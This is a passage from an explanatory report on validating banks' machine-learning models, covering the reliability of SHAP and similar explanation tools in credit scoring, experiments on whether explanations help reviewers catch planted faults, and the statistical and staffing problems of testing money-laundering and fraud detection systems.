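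The post gives its authors' own views, not necessarily those of the Bank, where both work on reviewing and developing models. But the Bank's supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority, had already used the research. The slides for the Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), held with firms that October, cite it as forthcoming. They state that using such techniques on a machine learning model is "likely to mislead" about the importance of its inputs, and therefore about how it behaves. The regulator presented this as its current thinking, not as a rule, but it is a strong statement about tools that the same slides describe as commonly used.

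Earlier work at the Banco de España found that explainability tools ranked inputs imperfectly even when the inputs had little correlation. In *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, Alonso and Carbó (2022) generated 250 datasets that resembled credit files, with an average of 71 inputs and nearly 100,000 rows. They set each input's importance by how much they corrupted it with noise, missing values and misplaced entries. They then trained boosted trees and neural networks to predict default, and compared the true ranking of inputs with those from SHAP and permutation importance. They scored the match from 0 to 1, with the top ten inputs carrying 78% of the weight.

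SHAP averaged 0.66 on the boosted trees and 0.56 on the neural networks, while permutation importance averaged 0.56 on both. Two random orderings of 71 inputs would score roughly 0.2, so the tools recovered much of the true order. But SHAP's scores for boosted trees ranged from 0.34 to 0.87 across the datasets. In one example, SHAP correctly ranked the most important of 76 inputs first but put the second and third most important 10th and 15th. Correlations between inputs were all between -10% and 10%, so they cannot explain much of the error. Alonso and Carbó suggest that the boosted trees may have had better explanations because they predicted better, with an average AUC of 0.88 against 0.83 for the neural networks.

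### True to the model or true to the data

That suggestion points to a weakness in both simulations as tests of the tools. They compare each explanation with the process that generated the data, but a tool examines only the model. If a model has learned to use the wrong inputs, an accurate explanation of it will not match that process, and the simulation will count the mismatch as the tool's error.

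The roundtable slides contain evidence that this happened. They list each tool's ten highest-ranked inputs for each model, apparently from a single run of the simulation. For the neural network, all four tools picked the same ten inputs, though in different orders. Only four of those belonged to the true top ten, and one was 46th out of 50. For the gradient-boosting model, the tools agreed on nine of their ten inputs. For the linear regression, each tool recovered eight or nine of the true ten.

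The four tools gave closely matching results for the neural network, which would be unlikely if they were simply unreliable. The more natural explanation is that the network used inputs of little true importance because they were correlated with important ones. The match does not prove this, since all four tools alter inputs without regard to the correlations and could share an error. But the regulator's statement that the tools mislead about the model's behaviour is stronger than this experiment can support.

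Researchers have argued for years about which standard is right. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming inputs are independent can produce very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model, and propose a way to estimate conditional SHAP values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes their objection as being that the software runs the model on impossible combinations of inputs, such as a large loan with a tiny monthly repayment. The same survey reports the opposing view of Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum that conditional SHAP confuses association with cause, because it can attribute part of a prediction to an input merely because that input is correlated with another.

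Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. In one of their tests, a linear model of mortality did not use body mass index, but conditional SHAP still assigned it importance because it was correlated with inputs the model did use. They also fitted a logistic regression to LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP value, and set them to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This result was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model interventional SHAP measures the effect of moving an input to its average. Even so, interventional SHAP is useful for showing an applicant what lay behind a particular lender's score. Conditional SHAP did better when they looked for the genes that determined a simulated response to a cancer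 drug, finding more of the right ones.

The legal wording quoted earlier favours interventional SHAP for refusal letters, since an input the model never used is not a factor "actually scored". Conditional SHAP has an advantage in a search for proxies, because it can show that scores vary with a trait missing from the model. Chen and colleagues note that a plain correlation analysis can do this too. A validator judging conceptual soundness needs to know what the model uses and whether that makes sense for borrowers, and SHAP values cannot answer the second question.

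Two parts of the Bank of England warning still hold despite the dispute. First, a ranking from one of these tools doesn't show what makes borrowers default, and a validator who reads it that way will often be wrong when inputs are correlated. Second, the impossible combinations of inputs matter even when the validator only wants to understand the model. A boosted-tree model has no training data for a large loan with a tiny repayment, so its prediction for such a loan is close to arbitrary, but SHAP still includes that prediction in the average it uses to calculate its values.

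### Tests of the tools on real credit models

Blattner and colleagues, from the research organisation FinRegLab and Stanford University, came closer to testing whether the tools describe the model. They used US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 and tools from seven technology companies, along with open-source versions. Six of the companies took part in the tests on refusals. For 3,000 applicants with a predicted default risk above 10%, most of the tools had to identify the four inputs that did most to cause each refusal.

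The researchers then looked for other applicants with nearly the same values on those four inputs. If the four inputs explained the refusal, the model should have refused these similar applicants too. When the researchers picked four inputs at random, the complex models would have accepted 33% of the similar applicants. The inputs picked by LIME did little better, at 28%, with a worst result of 42%. With the four inputs that had the largest positive SHAP values, the share was 4%.

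A second test changed the four inputs, mostly in the applicant's favour, and measured the effect on the prediction. Changing the inputs SHAP identified lowered the predicted default risk by an average of four percentage points, while changing randomly chosen inputs had almost no effect. For every complex model, changing SHAP's inputs also had a larger effect than changing the inputs most closely correlated with them, a distinction the look-alike test could not make. But changing four inputs brought only 13% of the refused applicants below the 10% threshold, since a model with hundreds of inputs gives little weight to any one of them.

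Small choices in how people used SHAP made a large difference. Some participants ranked inputs by the absolute size of the SHAP value, so their lists could include inputs that had counted in the applicant's favour. With this method, the model would have accepted up to 24% of the look-alikes. A validator who checks only that the bank uses SHAP would miss this.

The tests show that some tools beat random choice by a wide margin. They cannot show that the four inputs were the right ones, because nobody knew the true reasons. The data provider had masked some of the input names, and the researchers did not test how lenders turn inputs into the written reasons in applicants' letters. That step can introduce further errors. For example, a bank may want to give "mortgage arrears" as one reason when the model has separate inputs for 30, 60 and 90 days late. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted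 Credit Models* (2026) points out that adding up the SHAP values of the separate inputs does not generally give the SHAP value of the group.

The results on proxies were less useful to banks. Some tools found inputs that accounted for much of the disparity between groups. But when the researchers dropped the few inputs that companies had identified as the main causes, fairness did not improve significantly and the predictions became clearly worse. When a model has hundreds of correlated inputs, the remaining ones can carry the same information as those dropped. A validator can therefore use the tools to find the inputs that contribute most to a disparity, but should not assume that dropping them will remove it.

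### Why conditional and causal SHAP are hard to use at scale

Conditional SHAP avoids impossible combinations of inputs, but it requires the distribution of the missing inputs given the known ones. For eighty inputs there are more than 10²⁴ possible sets of known inputs, each with its own conditional distribution. A bank cannot estimate these directly from its records, because few borrowers, if any, match the applicant on thirty inputs at once. It has to assume that the data follow a particular distribution, such as a multivariate normal, or train a further model to fill in the missing inputs, which the validator must then check as well.

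Chen and colleagues studied the easiest case, a linear model whose inputs they assumed were normally distributed. For their gene data, even an approximation from 1,000 samples took six hours on a laptop. Fitting a different linear model that spread the weight among correlated inputs took seconds and found the right genes about as well. Credit data are harder to work with because they mix amounts, dates, categories and missing values.

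Causal SHAP also requires the user to supply a diagram of which inputs influence which, because it replaces correlation with the effect of changing an input. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows how much the results depend on this diagram. If two correlated inputs have a common cause, the causal values equal those that ignore the correlation. If each input influences the other, they equal the conditional values. For the model 2x₁ in the earlier example, the first assumption gives (2, 0) and the second gives (1, 1). The data are the same in both cases, so a validator would have to use knowledge of borrowers to decide which diagram is right.

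Cickovic and Serafino conclude that both methods need a lot of computation, are fragile when there are many inputs, and are largely impractical for routine use. They suggest explaining related inputs in groups, or testing how the output responds to structured changes in the inputs.

### Reruns, refits and rival tools

The SHAP formula gives one result for a given model, applicant and background, but a bank can change the background every time it runs the software. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* by explaining the same predictions of the same models five times, each time with a new background sample of 100 borrowers, a size common in the software's own tutorials.

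The worst results came from a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset with ten inputs. The top-ranked input differed between pairs of runs for the same applicant in 42.9% of cases. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%. For the same type of network on a small German credit dataset, one input ranked first in about 96% of runs. The SHAP values themselves changed very little in either case. But when several inputs contribute almost equally, a tiny change is enough to alter their order, which is all that a refusal letter shows.

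Even clear-cut predictions could have unstable explanations, so the model's confidence was not a reliable guide to stability. Summarising the background borrowers into a few clusters made the runs agree with each other, but the top three inputs then often differed from those found with the full background data. These findings for the neural network may not apply directly to a bank's boosted trees, for which TreeSHAP avoids much of the sampling. The choice of background borrowers still affects TreeSHAP when it uses background data, so a validator needs to know which borrowers the bank compared the applicant with, and why.

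Rankings also change when a bank retrains its model. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 boosted-tree models on the same 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, with identical settings and different random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate. The customer's credit limit had the highest average SHAP value in 96 of them, and the same input ranked last of 79 in all 100. The rankings in between varied much more. One input, which recorded whether the customer was using revolving credit in August 2005, took 25 different positions between 15th and 61st.

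Overall agreement among the 100 rankings was nevertheless 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a validator who asked only for that figure would not learn that the middle of the ranking was unstable. The changes in SHAP's rankings probably reflected real differences between the models, which made similar predictions in slightly different ways. This is tolerable for conceptual soundness, because the main inputs stayed near the top. It is more awkward for an applicant whose refusal depended on one of the middle inputs, since the stated reason might change at the next refit even if the applicant's circumstances had not.

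Explanations can also differ sharply between similar people. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives an example in which, among people of almost the same age, some had positive SHAP values for age and others had negative ones. SHAP values are only as stable as the model. A validator who inspects a few applicants may draw the wrong conclusion about the rest.

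Running a second tool is a weak check on the first. In a credit risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs, but their agreement on the order was not statistically significant. The input LIME ranked first, whether the borrower owned a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found less overlap on the German credit data, where LIME shared only six of its top ten inputs with several versions of SHAP. The SHAP versions all had the same top ten, as expected of methods that use the same formula, so their agreement adds little evidence.

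When two tools rank a model's inputs differently, validators can learn more by changing the disputed input and checking how the model's output changes. Averaging the rankings does not help, because it may produce an order that neither tool supports. In the FinRegLab tests, most disagreements between the better tools disappeared once the researchers grouped related inputs, which suggests that the tools had often highlighted different inputs from the same group.

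This assumes that the developers want the validator to understand the model. Galinkin cites research showing that a model can be built so that explainability tools give misleading explanations of it. Because SHAP and LIME query the model with artificial cases, a developer could make it produce acceptable results on those cases and different ones on real applicants. Galinkin concludes that relying on such tools may be worse than not using them, which seems too harsh given how well SHAP did in the FinRegLab tests. But a validator should run the tools independently and compare the results with the model's behaviour on real applications, instead of accepting the charts in the developers' file.

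## Do explanations help reviewers find a model's faults?

A correct explanation helps a validator only if the validator interprets it properly and keeps looking. For the loan model that uses the number of calls from the collections desk, a SHAP chart would correctly show that the model depends heavily on that input. One validator will ask when the bank makes those calls, and discover the leak. Another will assume that people who get collections calls are obviously bad risks, conclude that the model makes sense, and move on. To find out which reaction is more common, researchers have to give explanations to people and count the faults they find, because comparing a tool's output with the model cannot show this.

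### Data scientists and planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave eleven data scientists at a large technology company a model, its data and a set of explanatory charts. The model predicted from 1994 US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five participants had SHAP charts of a boosted-tree model. The other six had a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per input, so a reader can look at each curve directly.

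The researchers had deliberately replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless developer might when filling in missing values. This put a sharp spike at 38 in the chart for age. Four of the eleven participants questioned the spike. One who did not said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

*Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (Baghele, 2021), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, repeated the exercise with ten data scientists at the Dutch bank ING. This time the data came from a credit file, and the model predicted whether a borrower would repay a home-equity credit line within two years. Both studies included the four faults below.

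| Planted fault | Found at the technology company (of 11) | Found at ING (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled in with the average | 4 | 9 |
| One category entered under three names | 1 | 1 |
| Two inputs with the same information | 3 | 2 |
| A number cut into arbitrary bands | 3 | 1 |

Both studies counted any sign of suspicion as a detection, but the technology company's staff made only 11 of a possible 44 detections and the ING staff 13 of 40. Nine of the ING staff's 13 detections were of the same spike, at 78 months in the average age of a borrower's accounts. That spike may be harder to explain away than one in earnings at age 38, though with samples this small the difference could have other causes.

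Participants who noticed a fault did not always follow it up. One ING participant proposed removing the affected records and fitting the model again, which is what a validator should do. Another called the jump "interesting" but still gave the explanation the top score for reasonableness. A third asked whether two inputs with nearly identical names were the same (they were), but then explained each one separately. Baghele found this kind of half-finished inquiry in five of the ten participants and outright over-reliance on the charts in three.

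Kaur and colleagues followed their small study with a survey of 197 people who had worked with machine learning. About half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important input appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than those who saw genuine charts, but they rated it about as ready for use. Roughly two-thirds of all respondents rated the model favourably for deployment. When the researchers asked what the score on the charts represented, at most 6% answered accurately for any type of chart, and about half had no real idea.

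The ING staff most resemble bank validators of all the people in these experiments. They worked with bank data and had nearly five years' experience of machine learning on average, and one of the four colleagues Baghele interviewed beforehand spoke of validating models. But they had about an hour with an unfamiliar file, whereas a validator would have weeks and the developers' documentation. They were also volunteers from a mailing to 148 people, and Baghele alone judged their answers. More seriously, neither study had a group working without charts. The studies show that people with explanations missed most planted faults, but they might have missed just as many, or more, without them.

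### Does seeing the formula help?

Experiments with a comparison group can test whether explanations help reviewers find a model's faults, and a study using apartment prices gave a discouraging result. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some could see its coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. The model used two inputs for some people and eight for others, but the researchers chose the apartments and coefficients so that everyone saw the same predictions.

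People who saw a formula with two inputs were the best at predicting the model's output, so they understood it better. The experiment ended by testing whether this helped them, using an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. Participants who could see the coefficients stayed closer to this bad prediction than those who could not, even though the $350,000 figure was on their screens. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

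People without a model made the best estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, although the model helped with ordinary apartments.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, they asked participants to price every apartment before they knew there was a model. Those who later saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes better than participants who saw them in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared.

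These participants were very unlike validators. They had no training in regression, earned a couple of dollars and were trying to guess a price, not review a model. A validator would probably have questioned the bathroom coefficient within minutes. The result still matters for validation because a linear formula is the most readable kind of model, and seeing it did not protect people from its error. Validators could also easily copy the two changes that helped, which were forming a view before looking at the model and having something point out the unusual cases.

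### Experiments on lending decisions

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority ran a similar test on credit in *Credit where credit is due* (2025). They showed 8,860 British adults five loan applications with an algorithm's decision on each, and paid them for correctly accepting or challenging the decisions. Three of the five decisions were wrong. In one, the algorithm had used a debt record that did not belong to the applicant. In another, it had refused an applicant solely because of a recent debt collection account, despite their income of £180,000 and their use of only 11% of their available credit. In the third, it had ignored relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

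The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four explanations. The simplest described all the data available to the algorithm. The others covered only the inputs it used, with increasing detail about how it used them.

| Result | All data available | Inputs used and their importance | The same, with sources and averages | The same, with the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the wrong debt record | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
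| Challenged the reliance on one input | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the neglect of relevant inputs | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident about disagreeing with a decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

Explaining the algorithm's logic made people slightly better at spotting the error in the data but worse at spotting errors in the logic itself. It also made them more confident. More than 90% recognized that the two correct decisions were correct, whichever explanation they had, so the explanations did not simply make people more willing to agree with every decision.

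The last two columns give the clearest comparison because their explanations differ only in whether they include the exact rule. Adding the rule lowered the share of people who challenged the reliance on one input from 71% to 59%. The first column is harder to compare with the others because only its explanation listed data the algorithm had not used, which may have reminded people of what was missing.

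Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it and did not ask whether it was a good rule. They did not test this idea, but a validator could easily make this mistake. Confirming that a model does what its documentation describes checks its implementation, not its conceptual soundness. A SHAP chart that shows missed payments raising the risk score, as expected, can lead a validator to assume that the model is conceptually sound without examining the question further.

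The subject is closer to a validator's work than apartment prices, but the participants were consumers judging single decisions made by a small decision tree. The researchers also used their own predictions of who would miss a payment to define which decisions were wrong. An experienced credit officer might defend refusing a high earner with a recent collection account.

There is less evidence from people who make lending decisions. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. This supports training reviewers to be sceptical. But encouraging people to be critical is different from giving them an explanation, and loan officers assess one applicant at a time, whereas validators assess the whole model.

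Incentives also affect whether people look at explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. This is a reason to keep validators' pay separate from the number of models they approve. In a secondary experiment, people undervalued explanations even when these improved their decisions, so explanations can help someone who has private information to combine with them.

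According to Cau (2025), the wider research is also inconclusive on whether explanations based on a model's inputs make users more accurate or less likely to over-rely on AI.

### How well banks think they understand their models

Banks are more confident than these experiments would justify. Between May and August 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops with 13 banks that used AI. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) gives their answers on whether they could explain their systems:

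| Use | Fully explainable | Partially explainable | Not explainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Fraud detection | 8 | 1 | 2 |

The banks reported these answers themselves, and the ECB states that they are not a supervisory assessment. The fraud answers total eleven, although the ECB counted only ten banks using AI for fraud detection, so the figures are best read as approximate.

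A bigger problem is that the banks did not agree on what "explainable" meant. Some could name the risk drivers behind a result but could not describe in detail how the model had reached it. One bank might call that full explainability and another partial. The six banks in the first row therefore did not all meet the same standard, and may not have applied one at all.

In *AI's impact on banking*, the supervisors' own article about the workshops, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) add that a few banks seemed to lack full transparency about how some of their models arrived at results. They also report that the banks used neural networks mainly for fraud detection, and decision-tree methods for both fraud detection and credit scoring. That may be why the only "not explainable" answers concerned fraud. The supervisors warn against generalising from such a small sample, which the ECB drew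 from banks already using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection.

British firms made more modest claims in the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority surveys cited earlier. Nearly half said in 2024 that they only partly understood their AI, and about a quarter said in the 2026 survey that they understood their third-party systems in depth.

The earlier figure covers all the AI a firm uses and the later one covers only systems from outside suppliers, so the two do not show that understanding has fallen since 2024. This difference probably also explains much of the contrast with the ECB workshops, where most banks had built their own credit and fraud models. A bank has the code and development data for a model it built, so it can at least try to explain it. But all these figures are self-assessments, and in the experiments, people's belief that they understood a model was often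 a poor guide to whether they could find its faults.

### The argument that explanations create false assurance

These findings suggest that an explanation could leave a bank worse off than having none, because explanations may make people feel they understand a model. The British credit trial supports this, since confidence rose by four to six percentage points as accuracy fell by three to seven. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' first study rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7, on average, while missing three-quarters of the faults in the table above. The ING staff also missed most of the faults, but the explanations did not reassure them. They rated their understanding at 4.9 and their willingness to deploy the model at only 2.85, citing its low accuracy, the lack of information about correlated inputs and the unclear charts.

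The argument also holds only if this feeling of understanding is misplaced. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that people who misread explanations were overconfident, and that people were more likely to misread the explanations that were easiest to follow. They tended to infer information that the explanation did not contain. A validator makes this mistake by treating a ranking of a model's inputs as a ranking of what makes borrowers default. However, in the survey of 197 people, those who were more confident in their reading tended to read the charts more accurately (a correlation of 0.49).

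The argument depends most on its next step, that people who feel they understand a model stop looking for faults. Only the apartment and credit experiments had the comparison groups needed to test whether explanations make detection worse. In both, people who saw more of the model's logic missed more of its errors. Neither experiment measured how hard participants looked for errors, so they may have been overloaded rather than complacent. Both experiments also used members of the public rather than model validators.

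The final step in the argument is that reviewers across the bank take comfort from the same SHAP charts. A validator puts the charts in the report, a committee reads that the model is explainable, and an auditor notes that the validator ran an explainability tool, but nobody has asked when the collections desk makes its calls. None of the experiments covers this step. It is plausible, especially where the bank has never defined "explainable", but the evidence for it is circumstantial. The argument applies even when the explanations are accurate. Where the tool also ranks correlated inputs wrongly, as in the Bank of England simulation, the reviewers are relying on incorrect charts.

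Defenders of the tools can reply that a trained validator does not judge a model by one chart. Basic data checks would have revealed faults in the table above. A count of the ages in the census file would have shown far too many high earners aged exactly 38, a list of the categories would have shown three names for one employer, and a correlation table would have shown the duplicated inputs. None of these checks requires SHAP, and a validator who did them first would know which faults to suspect when reading the charts. The ING staff had some of this instinct, as several asked for correlations or wanted to check the results with the business.

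Some evidence suggests that training would help. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and thought the model less ready for use. The effect was modest, however. Experience had a correlation of −0.27 with confidence in the model (about 7% of the variation), and one person with four years' experience saw no red flags in the rearranged charts. Experience also differs from training in how to challenge a model. The loan-officer experiment is more promising on that point, because the encouragement to be critical came before the better decisions.

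There appears to be no published experiment that gives bank validators faulty models and compares explanation charts alone, other tests alone and the two together. For now, the evidence that explanations alone are a weak safeguard is considerably stronger than the evidence that they harm trained reviewers who also run other tests. A bank could run such an experiment by planting known faults in copies of old models.

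In the meantime, the apartment experiments suggest a simple precaution. Validators can write down what they expect before they open the charts. For the loan model, they would list the facts a bank can know on the day someone applies. Calls from the collections desk would not be on the list, so validators would find it hard to explain away their appearance near the top of the SHAP ranking.

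## Why are money-laundering and fraud models so hard to validate?

Validators of money-laundering models mostly cannot compare the predictions with what customers did, because a launderer whom the bank misses looks like any other customer. Credit models are easier to check because the bank eventually learns whether borrowers repaid, although this can take two years and leaves out the applicants it refused. Fraud models are also easier to check than money-laundering models, since victims complain, but fraudsters change their methods once a model starts to catch them.

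### From payment to suspicious activity report

Banks must by law look for signs of money laundering and report them. Most use transaction monitoring software, which applies rules to each customer's payments. One rule might flag anyone who makes several cash deposits of just under $10,000 in a month, since US banks have to report cash transactions above that amount. Other software scores customers by adding up points for different warning signs. If a customer triggers a rule or scores above a threshold, the software raises an alert. An investigator looks at the customer's history and either closes the alert or passes it to a more senior colleague, who decides whether to file a suspicious activity report with a government agency, such as the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) in the United States.

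Sanctions screening works similarly. Software compares the names of customers and payees with official lists of people whose assets governments have frozen, and staff review the possible matches.

Banks can use machine learning at several points in screening and monitoring. In *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, Dupont, Fliche and Yang (2020) describe two projects they studied for the French banking supervisor. In the first, a neural network sorted the alerts raised by sanctions screening software and sent the more serious ones straight to senior reviewers, which cut the junior team's workload by about 10%. In the second, a model examined all transactions and raised its own alerts on customers whom the rules had not flagged in the previous three months. The share of alerts that led to a suspicious activity report doubled.

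The first model is much easier to validate because junior staff went on labelling the same alerts in parallel, so the bank could compare their decisions with the network's. The second model is meant to find cases the rules miss, and no bank has a list of those cases to check the model against.

### Who reports a missed case?

When a fraud model misses a payment made with a stolen card, the cardholder sees it on a statement and calls the bank. Deloitte's *The State of Financial Crime Model Risk Management* treats this feedback as the main difference between fraud and money-laundering models. Missed fraud by outsiders almost always leads to a complaint, while missed laundering rarely produces any signal.

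Fraud data have gaps too. Complaints can take weeks to arrive, so the fraud count for the most recent month is always too low. If the bank blocks a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was genuine. Nobody complains when the customer is the fraudster, such as someone who borrows with no intention of repaying. Still, a validator who waits a few months can count most of the frauds a model missed.

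Customers who launder money try to avoid the bank's notice, so the bank learns about missed cases only by chance, perhaps from a police inquiry or a suspicious branch employee. To judge whether a model was right, it relies mainly on its own investigators' decisions about past alerts, and even a filed report shows only that somebody was suspicious. The US banking agencies' *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (Federal Reserve, 2021) gives this lack of information about outcomes as a reason why some money-laundering models may need different tests from other models.

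### Training on past reports

Developers need examples of laundering to train a money-laundering model, and the obvious source is the bank's past suspicious activity reports. Suppose a bank has 500 customers who launder money through repeated cash deposits and 500 companies that do it through inflated invoices. Its rules flag cash deposits, so investigators have reported the first group and never examined the second. The training data therefore label the cash depositors as suspicious and everyone else, including the 500 companies, as normal. A model trained on these data will become good at spotting cash depositors, but it will also learn to treat inflated invoices as typical of honest customers.

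Testing the model on held-back data won't reveal the problem, because those data have the same labels. The test counts the model as correct both when it flags the cash depositors and when it gives the companies low scores. If a rival model flagged the companies, the test would count those flags as false alarms, so the better model would appear to perform worse. A SHAP chart would not help much either, because it would show cash deposits as the most important input, which is what any compliance officer would expect.

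The French bank with the second model partly avoided this. According to Dupont and colleagues, half of its training examples were alerts that staff had raised by hand and reviewers had confirmed. The old rules had given many of those cases a suspicion score of zero, so the model could learn from cases the software had missed. But it still couldn't learn from cases that nobody at the bank had noticed.

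### Accuracy when crime is rare

In the invented example below, a bank monitors a million customers for a month, and one in a thousand of them is laundering money.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launderers | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Other customers | 9,400 | 989,600 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system classifies 990,200 customers correctly, so its accuracy is 99.0%. Software that never raised an alert would score 99.9%. Fewer than 1% of innocent customers trigger an alert, but they make up 94% of the investigators' work.

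Precision and recall are more useful measures. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 600 out of 10,000, or 6%. Recall is the share of launderers the system catches, here 60%. The bank can estimate precision because its investigators have looked at every alert, but it cannot calculate recall because it does not know about the 400 launderers the system missed.

Suppose there were really 6,000 launderers and the system caught the same 600. Recall would fall from 60% to 10%, but accuracy would fall only to 98.5%, and the bank's records would be identical: 10,000 alerts, 600 reports and 990,000 customers whom nobody investigated. Someone reading a validation report that covers only alert volumes and the share of alerts that lead to reports could not tell which situation the bank was in.

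Investigating random customers who had triggered no alert would be the equivalent of approving loan applicants at random. In the first version of the example, about one in 2,500 of these customers is a launderer, so finding ten would take around 25,000 investigations, two and a half times the normal monthly workload. The second bank that Dupont and colleagues studied decided against having junior staff look for missed cases this way, because its AI team thought any useful sample would be too large.

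### A below-the-line test

The usual compromise is below-the-line testing, in which investigators review a sample of cases that fell just short of triggering an alert. If many are suspicious, the threshold is too high.

Suppose that a system raises an alert at a score of 80, and that 20,000 cases scored between 70 and 80. The bank draws 500 of them at random and investigators find nothing suspicious. The bank might conclude that the band is clean. But if a proportion p of the band is suspicious, the chance that a random sample of 500 contains no suspicious case is about (1 − p)^500. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

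(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006

The sample is therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 0.6%, or roughly 120 suspicious cases in the band. (A shortcut is to divide 3 by the sample size.) To bring that limit down to 20 cases, investigators would have to review a sample of nearly 3,000.

The test also doesn't cover cases that scored below 70. If this were the bank in the table, as many as 120 of the 400 missed launderers could be in the band, and at least 280 would be among the other 970,000 customers without an alert. This gap is a particular concern with a machine learning model trained on past reports. The model has learned to treat the companies with inflated invoices as normal, so they would probably score far below 70.

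### What the tester has to know

The calculation depends on assumptions that a validator has to check, including that investigators recognize every suspicious case they see. If they spot only half, the upper limit doubles to about 240. So the validator needs to know who reviewed the sample, how long they spent on each case, and whether they could see the customer's accounts in other parts of the bank.

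A clean result for the whole band can also hide a problem in one part of it. Suppose that 1,000 of the 20,000 cases are small trading companies with many foreign payments. A random sample of 500 will include only about 25 of these companies. Finding nothing in 25 cases is consistent with a laundering rate of up to 11%, so the group could contain more than 100 launderers. A validator who knows how trade-based laundering works would sample these companies separately. Reviewing 300 of them and finding nothing would lower the upper limit to fewer than ten launderers.

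The validator also has to know the software well enough to see which cases it excludes regardless of the alert threshold. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes an example at U.S. Bank. If an account had generated an alert in the past 90 days, the bank's system would not generate another, however suspicious the new activity looked. A limited review in 2013 found that this setting had suppressed about 6,900 alerts worth investigating in just three of the bank's monitoring rules. A sample of cases just below the threshold would have missed them, because many could have been well above it.

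A good below-the-line test therefore requires some statistics, knowledge of how criminals move money and a detailed understanding of one bank's software. Few people are likely to have all three. The second French bank tried to build teams of people with both machine learning and business experience, which Dupont and colleagues call "dual skillsets".

### How many banks have the staff?

The best figures on validators' expertise in this area come from Deloitte's *Scaling model risk management to facilitate responsible growth leveraging advanced technology* (2025), a survey of 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa conducted between July and September 2025. Only 40% said they had dedicated model risk staff with the expertise to validate financial-crime models. Among the banks that used AI or machine learning, 58% used it for money-laundering controls, fraud detection or customer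 checks, more than for any other purpose.

The survey also asked what made these models hard to validate:

| Difficulty | Share of banks |
|---|---|
| Measuring performance or effectiveness | 57% |
| Data quality | 48% |
| Lack of industry standards or benchmarks | 45% |
| Limited historical data | 26% |
| Model complexity | 26% |
| Changing regulatory requirements | 24% |
| Limited specialized expertise | 17% |

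The last row is surprising, given that 60% of banks had no dedicated expert staff. Some banks may have no difficulty to report because they hire outside validators or don't validate these models at all. Others may not notice that they need the expertise. A team that has never tried to estimate how much laundering its system misses will probably not list a shortage of people who can do so. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. Deloitte calls the expertise gap "pronounced" and recommends that banks invest in specialists, but it has an interest in that conclusion because it sells model risk services to banks.

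Many banks do not include these systems in model risk management (MRM). In Deloitte's article on the results, 44% of banks had brought their money-laundering, fraud and customer-check models into their MRM framework. The full report gives 48% for a more general question about financial-crime models, so the share is probably best described as "just under half". More than two-thirds of large banks (balance sheets above €100 billion) included the models, compared with just over a third of smaller ones. Large banks were also far more likely to have dedicated expert staff, though Deloitte gives no percentages for this. Some large banks were validating well over 100 financial-crime models, while many small and medium-sized banks had 15 or fewer, and some had none.

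Part of the gap comes from how banks define a model. Only 56% of the banks said they used transaction monitoring models, although nearly all banks have to monitor transactions somehow. The rest presumably have systems that they don't call models.

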